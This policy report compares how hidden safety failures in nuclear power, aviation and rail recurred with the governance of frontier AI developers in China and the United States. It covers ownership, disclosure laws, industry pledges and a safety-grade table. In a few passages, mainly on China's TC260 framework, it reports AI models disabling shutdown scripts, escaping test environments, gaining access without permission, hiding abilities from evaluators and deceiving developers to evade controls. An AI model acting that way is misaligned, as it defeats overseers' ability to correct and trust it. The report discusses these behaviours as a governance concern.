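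TEPCO had a reason to lie because Japan had no standard for which cracks a reactor could safely run with, so reporting even a harmless crack could mean a long and expensive shutdown. TEPCO maintained that the cracks were not dangerous. That may have been true of most of them, but nobody outside the company could check while the records were false.

In 2007 TEPCO made a more serious disclosure. It admitted that in 1978 several control rods had slipped out of place in a Fukushima reactor that was shut down for inspection, and that a nuclear reaction had probably continued for more than seven hours. In 1999 control rods slipped at Shika, another Japanese utility's plant, and started an unplanned reaction that lasted about 15 minutes. That utility also hid the event until 2007. If TEPCO had reported the 1978 accident, engineers at Shika would have had 21 years to prevent a similar one.

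Both utilities were private, but neither faced much competition. They hid these events from the regulator as well as the public, whereas Macmillan hid Penney's report only from the public. TEPCO's secrecy was more dangerous in that respect, because nobody with the power to order repairs elsewhere knew of the problem.

### Making it safe for pilots to report

People are more likely to admit a mistake if they don't expect to lose their job over it. The American aviation industry learned this from a crash that news of an earlier near miss could have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to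 warn TWA's.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the following year and now runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an independent third party, with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send in reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. An analyst removes anything that could identify the writer, and NASA promises not to share names with the FAA.

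The FAA also will not normally fine or suspend a pilot who reported a violation to NASA within ten days, even if it discovers the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the past five years may not qualify.

Pilots have a selfish reason to report their own mistakes to NASA. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, and the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of finding out and would suspend the pilot for 60 days. Staying silent would mean an expected suspension of 6 days. Confessing to the FAA without protection would mean the full 60. Reporting to NASA would mean no suspension, even if the FAA found out, and would also help other pilots.

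The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. It has sent out more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Anyone can search a database of the anonymous reports, so the public can learn about hazards without finding out who made the mistake.

It is hard to say how many lives this has saved. American flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too. The reports are voluntary, so they can't provide a reliable accident rate either. NASA also has no power to make the FAA or an airline act on an alert.

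Collecting information also does not ensure that anyone uses it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come unusually close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already held the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

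By 1986 NASA had been running a confidential reporting system for aviation for ten years, yet its launch director never heard that engineers objected to launching Challenger. NASA set up a similar system for its own staff and contractors the following year.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged colleagues to send clear instructions to other plants. They had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

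The reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It sends teams of specialists, many borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch operators at work, interview staff and give the plant a grade. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and tells other plants how to avoid them.

At an annual meeting, INPO shows chief executives how their plants compare, and few want theirs to be the worst. INPO's grades also affect premiums at the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves. This partly solves the problem Shavell described, where an insurer can't observe how much care its clients take. It also ties a utility's payments to its own safety, which Dubin and Rothwell's calculations supported.

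Peer pressure did not always work on its own. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987, after operators were found sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, argued that its influence depended partly on the threat of action by the government regulator.

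The average American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Average output also rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Fewer emergency shutdowns don't guarantee a lower risk of catastrophe.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. Neither the industry's own overseer, INPO, nor the government regulator, the NRC, had caught the damage while it was growing. The plant's owner later admitted that it had given the NRC false information.

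INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports. It says utilities would be less frank if they knew the public would read the results. In 1984 campaigners asked the NRC to release INPO reports that it held. The NRC refused, and a federal appeals court sided with it in 1992. So people who live near a reactor can't find out whether INPO considers it the worst in the country. But they can read the NRC's own inspection reports, which makes INPO's secrecy less worrying than it would be if INPO were the only inspector.

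The arrangement also suited an industry of regional monopolies. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by telling one in Ohio about a faulty valve, while a meltdown at either plant could have turned the public against both. INPO continued after many reactors began selling electricity in competitive markets, which suggests that rivals can keep sharing safety information once they have started. AI developers would probably find it harder to start, because describing a dangerous failure can also reveal how a new model works.

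### The Wenzhou collision

Chinese leaders need information too, and local officials have often withheld it. CECC's *Media Summary* (2004), another notice from the US commission on China, describes how local officials and mine owners used to ban or cover up reports of coal disasters. By late 2004 the government was letting journalists report them promptly. A free press mainly informs the public, but even a partly free one can also show Beijing what its subordinates are hiding, including manipulated death counts.

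The same tension appeared after a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou on 23 July 2011, killing 40 people. The railway ministry owned the line, ran the trains and oversaw their safety. Within a day, workers buried part of a wrecked carriage at the site. The ministry's spokesman said this was to make the ground firm enough for rescue equipment, but many people suspected a cover-up. People posted millions of angry messages on Chinese social media, and several newspapers kept investigating after the authorities told them to stick to the official version.

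The premier, Wen Jiabao, visited the site and promised an open inquiry. The government reorganised the investigating team after critics objected that it included a railway official. In its report, published in December 2011, the team found that lightning had damaged signalling equipment with serious design flaws, so a signal showed a clear track when a train was on it. The team also found that the ministry had approved the equipment without proper checks and that staff had handled the emergency badly. The government disciplined 54 people.

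The public could therefore read a detailed and critical account within about five months, far sooner than it could read Penney's report. The account still came too late for passengers on two Shanghai metro trains that collided in September 2011, injuring more than 270 people. A signalling failure had forced staff to direct trains by telephone. The technical causes of the two accidents were different, but in both, staff failed to keep trains apart after their signals stopped working.

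In 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry and separated its safety regulator from the company that runs the trains. By 2025 the high-speed network was several times as long as at the time of the crash and had not had another collision on that scale. The new regulator, better equipment and slower trains may all have helped, so this record can't be attributed to the published report alone. But Wenzhou shows that a one-party state can investigate itself in public when its leaders decide to, though it is less clear that they would have done so without the public anger.

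### Safe airlines and a missing report

China's airlines suggest that a state can greatly improve safety without telling the public much. The airlines had a terrible record in the early 1990s, including crashes that killed 141 people in 1992 and 160 in 1994. The government then slowed the industry's growth, brought in American advisers and made airlines replace old aircraft. It also required them to install recorders that let supervisors check for unsafe flying after every trip, whether or not the pilot admitted a mistake.

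After a crash in August 2010, Chinese airlines went more than 11 years without another fatal accident. The three largest are state-owned, although they compete with each other and sell shares to the public. Chinese airlines made very roughly 40 million flights between that crash and March 2022, when China Eastern flight 5735 crashed, killing everyone on board. Counting flight 5735, Barnett and Wang's measure gives a passenger's risk of death of about 1 in 40 million per flight. Because this estimate depends on one crash, the true risk could have been far lower, or as high as 1 in 7 million. American airlines, which are private, were also extremely safe in those years, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that either state or private ownership is safer.

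China also punishes mistakes more harshly than NASA's system does. A court sentenced the captain in the 2010 crash to three years in prison. Such sentences could discourage pilots from reporting errors, although a Chinese university has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since the 2000s. The recorders may partly make up for missing reports, but they can't show why a pilot made a mistake.

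China Eastern Flight 5735 was cruising at 29,000 feet when it dived into a hillside in southern China, killing 132 people. International guidelines call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report ideally within a year, with a statement on each anniversary until the final report is published (Tuoi Tre News, *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers*, 2026). China's aviation regulator published its preliminary report on time and short updates in 2023 and 2024. It issued no statement on the 2025 or 2026 anniversary, and by mid-November 2026 it had not published a final report.

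Most of what the public knows about the cause of the China Eastern crash comes from the United States. American investigators had helped read the flight recorders because Boeing built the aircraft. In 2026 they released a 2022 technical document that a Chinese citizen had requested under American freedom of information law. It shows that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the "cutoff" position during the flight. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026), thinks the dive was deliberate and that two people may have fought over the controls. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, considers the evidence of a struggle inconclusive.

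The data don't identify who moved the switches or why. In *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026), the Australian aviation expert Tony Stanton said that the document should not be treated as a final report. The cockpit voice recorder might settle the matter. American investigators recovered four recordings from it and sent them to the Chinese regulator without keeping copies. The regulator has denied that the crash was intentional.

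Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have withheld the final report on the crash, citing national security. If a pilot crashed the plane deliberately, the findings would probably cover mental health, medical checks and who should be in the cockpit, none of which seems militarily sensitive. Chinese leaders also treat major disasters as possible threats to social stability, and censors deleted reports and discussion in the days after the crash.

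China Eastern may have learned something anyway. According to a Chinese news report cited by Fortune (2022), it soon introduced stricter rules on cockpit crews' experience, requiring either two senior captains or two flight instructors alongside a senior co-pilot. The regulator may also have advised other Chinese airlines privately. But foreign airlines and doctors haven't seen the findings, so they can't learn from them. By contrast, after a Germanwings pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the Alps in 2015, French investigators published a full report within a year, with recommendations on how doctors and airlines should handle pilots' mental illness.

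Many countries besides China fail to publish accident reports. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) cites an airline trade group's estimate that final reports appear for only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules. Investigators often lack staff or expertise, and some governments find suspected deliberate crashes too sensitive to report on. The lack of a final report on Flight 5735 is unusual because China has many experienced investigators and published a critical report on the Wenzhou train crash within months.

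### Does secrecy predict repeated failure?

The Mayak and TEPCO cases might suggest that secrecy matters more than ownership. The table compares some cases in which lessons from an early event could have prevented a later one.

| Early event | Owner | Who learned from it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale fire, 1957 | State | Officials had the full report, and the public had a summary | No similar reactor fire in Britain |
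| Near miss at Dulles, 1974 | Private | United's own pilots | TWA crash, six weeks later |
| Leningrad reactor accident, 1975 | State | Operators at Chernobyl did not learn its cause | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Davis-Besse valve, 1977 | Private | The manufacturer, but other operators got no clear warning | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Fukushima control rods, 1978 | Private | Staff at TEPCO | Shika, 1999 |
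| Challenger, 1986 | State | Everyone, through a public report | Columbia, 2003, with different damage but similar management failures |
| Wenzhou, 2011 | State | Everyone, after five months | No high-speed collision on that scale by 2025 |

State or private ownership is a poor guide to which failures recurred. Before Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Shika and the TWA crash, the people who most needed the warning never received it, and only Chernobyl was state-owned. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the repeated failures either. The near miss at Dulles and the valve failure at Davis-Besse were not classified, but the companies had no reliable way to pass on a warning, or failed to use one. Columbia is the clearest exception to this pattern of missed warnings, because NASA had a long public report on Challenger and still repeated some of the same mistakes.

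When reactors share a fault, reporting the first accident can prevent others. Suppose 15 reactors have a fault that gives each a 3 per cent chance of an accident every year. If each plant hides its accident and fixes only its own reactor, the expected number of accidents over 20 years is about 6.8. If the first plant to have an accident warns the rest and they all fix the fault immediately, there will be only one. The result is the same whether a ministry or 15 companies own the reactors.

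The historical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because hidden accidents are more likely to be discovered if a similar accident follows. Suppose organisations hide 100 accidents, of which 10 are followed by a similar one. Investigators later uncover 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Half of the known cover-ups would have been followed by a similar accident, although the true share was a tenth. Researchers have no list of successful cover-ups with which to correct this bias.

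The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a failure is more likely to recur when people who run similar equipment don't hear about it. Public reporting can reach them, but INPO reaches them privately, and NASA's system does so without naming anyone. Publication also puts pressure on leaders who already know about a danger and would prefer to do nothing, as TEPCO's regulator did for two years.

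Ownership still affects how much an organisation can hide, since TEPCO could not stop newspapers from reporting the scandal once the regulator announced it. But China's government can suppress news about private companies as well as state-owned ones, so the Chinese public might not hear about a serious accident even at a private company.

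## Who controls frontier AI developers in China and the United States

The Chinese government's control over the news gives it some power over every AI company in the country, but that doesn't make them state programmes. Most leading Chinese developers still set their own goals and choose their own senior people, as all the leading American ones do. The bigger difference between the two countries is what each government can make a private company do.

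### Founders and shareholders in China

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has unusually firm control of the company. According to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, he also started High-Flyer, the hedge fund that supplied all of DeepSeek's money until 2026. In June the company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round open to outsiders, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. A source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang had promised investors he would do anything that would make AI models more intelligent, and had no interest in anything else.

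According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. Only a state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and kept its votes. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify these terms.

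More state money arrived later in the year, when DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identified several of them from company registration records. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, supplied about 7.7 per cent of the money in an investment vehicle that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, which gives it about 1.3 per cent of the company. Tencent's share of the vehicle is slightly larger.

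Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, answers to many more shareholders. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* notes that its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 and that it still loses money. It raised about $5 billion more in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026), and it is preparing a second listing in Shanghai. Several city governments invested in it before it went public.

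Z.ai's share price has been volatile. It closed at HK$2,094 in mid-June, the day after the company released a new model (Caixin, *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元*, 2026), and was HK$1,230 on 1 September. Gilje and Wittry found that listed coal companies took more risks when the price of coal was falling. Z.ai's managers may feel similar pressure to release the next model quickly, although nobody has shown that they cut corners because of it.

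Moonshot remains a private start-up, worth about $30 billion in June. Alibaba is one of its main backers and also competes with it through the Qwen models. Alibaba is a large commercial group listed in New York and Hong Kong.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which both depend on government backing, are the organisations closest to a state-directed programme. They do research and test other developers' models, but neither leads in building the most capable models.

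Liang's stated aim of building AGI also appears to differ from the government's. Chan (2026) argues in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build AGI but want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. The government has mostly tolerated Liang's pursuit of AGI, and has now bought a small part of his company, China's best-known AI developer.

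### How Beijing can steer a private company

The Chinese government's most direct power is over the release of models. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before releasing it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and be reasonably reliable. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can keep a service off the market by refusing to register it.

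That power covers only services for the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment. This is a large gap because a dangerous model could do harm before its release, for example by escaping from the computers its developer is testing it on.

The Chinese government can also buy influence. It announced an $8.2 billion AI fund in early 2025, and Chan describes a newer $138 billion venture capital fund whose priorities include robotics. Even a small stake can carry special rights. In 2021 a state-linked investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its three-person board. No one has reported a similar right attached to China Mobile's 1.3 per cent stake in DeepSeek, but the ByteDance case is a reason not to judge control by the size of a stake alone.

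Most sizeable Chinese companies also have a Communist Party branch, which the party can use to pass on instructions and learn what is happening inside the company. Outsiders can't easily tell how often a branch influences technical decisions at an AI start-up, and the existence of a branch is weak evidence of such influence.

Both governments have some control over Chinese developers through the supply of chips. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Nvidia, an American company, had held 90 per cent or more of that market before 2023. American export controls limit which foreign chips Chinese developers can buy, and Beijing has discouraged its largest technology companies from buying some of the foreign chips that are still allowed. As developers come to rely on Chinese chips, Beijing will probably gain more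 influence over how much computing power each developer gets.

Chinese officials can act quickly when they see a danger. In early 2026 Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself). The national cyber emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Because the state was mainly limiting use within its own organisations, it did not need a new law for private users.

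The state's many roles can also conflict. In a law review article cited by Zhang and colleagues, Angela Zhang argues that the government's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator create tensions that shape its AI rules. China's coal ministry had a similar conflict when it was responsible for both output and safety. An official who has helped to fund DeepSeek may hesitate to delay its next model.

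All these powers are better suited to stopping something than to finding a hidden fault. A regulator can hold back chips or refuse to register a model, but someone has to tell it that the model is dangerous. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, does not do this. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test frontier models itself, though some of its member organisations do. They also concluded that Chinese leaders are concerned about AI safety but put economic growth first.

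### American companies and their government

The leading American developers are also private, and several are controlled by their founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls xAI. Like Liang, these founders can resist impatient investors, but they can also overrule employees who want to slow down.

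OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit the power of shareholders. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors.

These arrangements don't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little by stopping if the others carry on. The race models predict this, and Anthropic's trust did not prevent it. One could also argue that the company was only admitting it could never have kept such a promise alone.

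American developers have far more money to spend on the AI race than Chinese developers. According to Chan, four companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years. The American figure is about nine times as much per company per year. This money should make the American companies better able to pay damages if they are held liable for harm, but it also makes delay more expensive, because an idle data centre earns nothing.

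The US government is an important customer of American AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government has also used its buying power to push a developer towards fewer restrictions on the use of its models. In February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

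The US government has less formal control over model releases than the Chinese government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, although Zhang and colleagues point out that generally only Congress can override them. For now, California and New York impose the main American duties written specifically for frontier developers.

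### Legal duties compared

The table sets those two state laws beside the main Chinese rules on AI services and cybersecurity incidents.

| | China | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | AI services since August 2023, incident rules since November 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Testing before release | Public services must register and pass a security assessment | No approval, but large developers must publish how they test for catastrophic risks and follow that plan | Much the same as California |
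| Who receives incident reports | Usually the provincial internet regulator | State emergency services office | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| How fast | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Publication | No duty to publish | Yearly anonymous summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |
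| Whistleblowers | No protection specific to AI staff | Protects staff who assess or manage the gravest risks | Nothing specific, though general employment law applies |
| Largest fine | 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the worst cybersecurity failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

China's deadlines are much shorter, but its incident rules deal with cybersecurity in general. They apply to attacks, faults and leaks that do significant harm, such as exposing the personal data of a million people. The rules might not cover an AI agent that broke out of a test environment but was caught before it did damage.

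California's law has a similar weakness. In most cases, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if someone has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would fall outside that definition. For example, a law worded this way would not have required United to report the 1974 near miss at Dulles airport, because nobody was hurt.

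Chinese regulators may reduce or waive a company's punishment if the company took reasonable precautions and reported the incident promptly. American pilots get similar protection when they report to NASA, but in China the regulator that receives the report can also punish the company. The regulator decides on leniency only after the report, so a company can't count on leniency when it reports.

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Suppose a developer expects that disclosing a reportable incident will delay a new model by two weeks, at a cost of $40 million. If the only penalty for not disclosing it is $1 million, the developer would save $39 million by staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from the threat of further penalties, lawsuits or a scandal. Chinese regulators have a stronger threat, because they can suspend a service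 altogether.

California's protection for whistleblowers could therefore matter more than its fines. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and cannot punish those responsible for assessing the gravest risks if they go to the authorities. However, most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller start-up with a very capable model would escape many of them, even though Shavell's model suggests that small firms have the weakest reasons to take care.

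None of these laws requires a developer to warn its rivals about a fault. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to share information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That is closer to what INPO does for reactor owners, but the forum does not send teams to inspect its members.

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. That month, the AI policy news site Transformer described three competing proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would bring American law closer to China's system of pre-release approval. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

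### Agents and loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese rules have begun to address dangers beyond chatbot output. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The duty to get better is vague, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken it.

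TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, has gone further in a voluntary document. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, gain computer access without permission or hide its true abilities from evaluators. It cites industry reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts and others escaped from isolated test environments and broke into real systems. It also notes that AI is starting to improve itself, and raises the question of whether progress could exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

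According to the framework, both closed and open-weight models have weaknesses. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders can't easily audit them. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't repair every copy. This second weakness is awkward for China, whose developers release many of their best models openly.

In this document TC260 recommends regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can try new technology under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. It also provides principles for grading risks and an appendix on managing agents. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority" but makes safety the starting point for governance, so a company could cite one or the other to defend almost any decision.

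The official language has become more specific. The 2024 edition of the framework said that future AI might acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and the following month a senior diplomat told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. Version 3.0 has no penalties of its own, but China has turned voluntary frameworks into binding rules before, so it may be a preview of that law.

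### What 17 Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments. They promised to assess models before making them public, keep testing them afterwards and fix the risks they found. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this pledge with one that developers made at a summit in Seoul that May. Singer finds some of the wording identical and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

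The most important difference is what a company promises to do when it finds a serious danger. In Seoul, developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The Chinese commitments contain no such red lines. They cover data and infrastructure protection more fully and include a promise on open-source safety. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have wanted to avoid anything that looked like overregulation after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

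An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the pledge. This makes it less voluntary than it sounds, since a Chinese company would have to think carefully before refusing. Singer also notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations shaped national rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not disclosed the results. The commitments may therefore have had some effect inside companies, but outsiders can't tell how much. The Seoul pledge did not guarantee openness either, since 8 of its 20 signatories, 3 of them Chinese, did not publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

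### Is it safety or censorship?

Some researchers doubt that Chinese officials and Western safety researchers mean the same thing by "AI safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the political system. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, found that the national standard companies use to prepare for the CAC's assessment lists 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

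One of the bodies behind the standard helped to write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, but added similar praise. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had helped to draft the standard, so China Media Project concludes that the pledge probably puts political security first too.

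The criticism is largely right about the binding rules. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to adopt stricter controls on catastrophic risk, agree that existing measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems. The industry ministry's planned benchmark appears to follow the same pattern. Chen reports that it will also cover 31 risks and that two of its six dimensions are content safety and "value alignment".

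A question bank is also likely to miss very rare failures. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something disastrous each time it is used would have an 82 per cent chance of answering 2,000 questions without doing so. With a million uses a day, it would do so about 100 times a day. Finding such faults requires tests designed to provoke the dangerous behaviour, especially when the danger comes from what an agent does over several hours.

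But a government that practises censorship can also worry about catastrophe, since a government obsessed with control has reason to fear a machine that escapes its control. Framework 3.0 describes dangers unrelated to criticism of the party, such as AI deceiving its evaluators. Singer and colleagues believe that several experts who advise the government are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

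Chinese regulators could also use their censorship system to make AI safer. They already have a list of models, a test before release and the power to suspend a service, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for dangerous capabilities. California can make developers publish their plans, but it has no equivalent power to hold a model back. China will have an advantage only if its regulators make the new tests compulsory and have staff who can tell whether a company has run them properly.

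### Accountability without a safety law

American companies answer to courts as well as regulators. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company introduced parental controls the following month. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages, like those accident investigators obtained from Boeing and BP. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and they can do little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

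Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their risks to investors, and can face penalties for misleading them. This will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they complete their planned listings. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax already have to publish accounts and other disclosures because they are listed in Hong Kong. However, investors mostly want to know about risks to the company, so these disclosures may leave out harm to everyone else.

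Departing staff have revealed problems that company filings would not have mentioned. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Journalists then discovered that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, and the company dropped the policy. The episode shows that a free press can stop a private company from silencing its staff.

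No public resignation of this kind at a Chinese developer is well known. Chinese researchers sometimes discuss the dangers of AI in general. In November 2025, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Accusing an employer of ignoring a specific danger would be much riskier, particularly if the government had invested in the company.

Chinese companies have more to fear from officials than American companies do. In 2022 the CAC fined Didi, a taxi-hailing company, 8.03 billion yuan (then about $1.2 billion) for mishandling data, which is about 1,200 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's AI law. It also fined two of Didi's top executives 1 million yuan each. Regulators can order an app off the market, as they did with Didi's, and the party can discipline officials who failed to supervise a company.

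Public embarrassment can push the authorities to act, as it did after the Wenzhou train crash, but only if censors let people hear about the problem. The Didi case began after the company listed its shares in New York despite official misgivings, so political displeasure may have mattered as much as concerns about data. A Chinese AI developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid angering the government, but this will make its models safer only when officials know about a danger and care more about preventing it than about hiding it.

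## What Chinese and American developers publish about safety

Outsiders rarely learn what officials in either country know about a particular AI model, so they have to judge a developer mostly by what it publishes, such as test results, a safety framework or a policy for staff who report hazards. American developers publish more on average, but the best and worst of them differ more than the two countries' averages do.

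### Nine companies, graded

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades, where an A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

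| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
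| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

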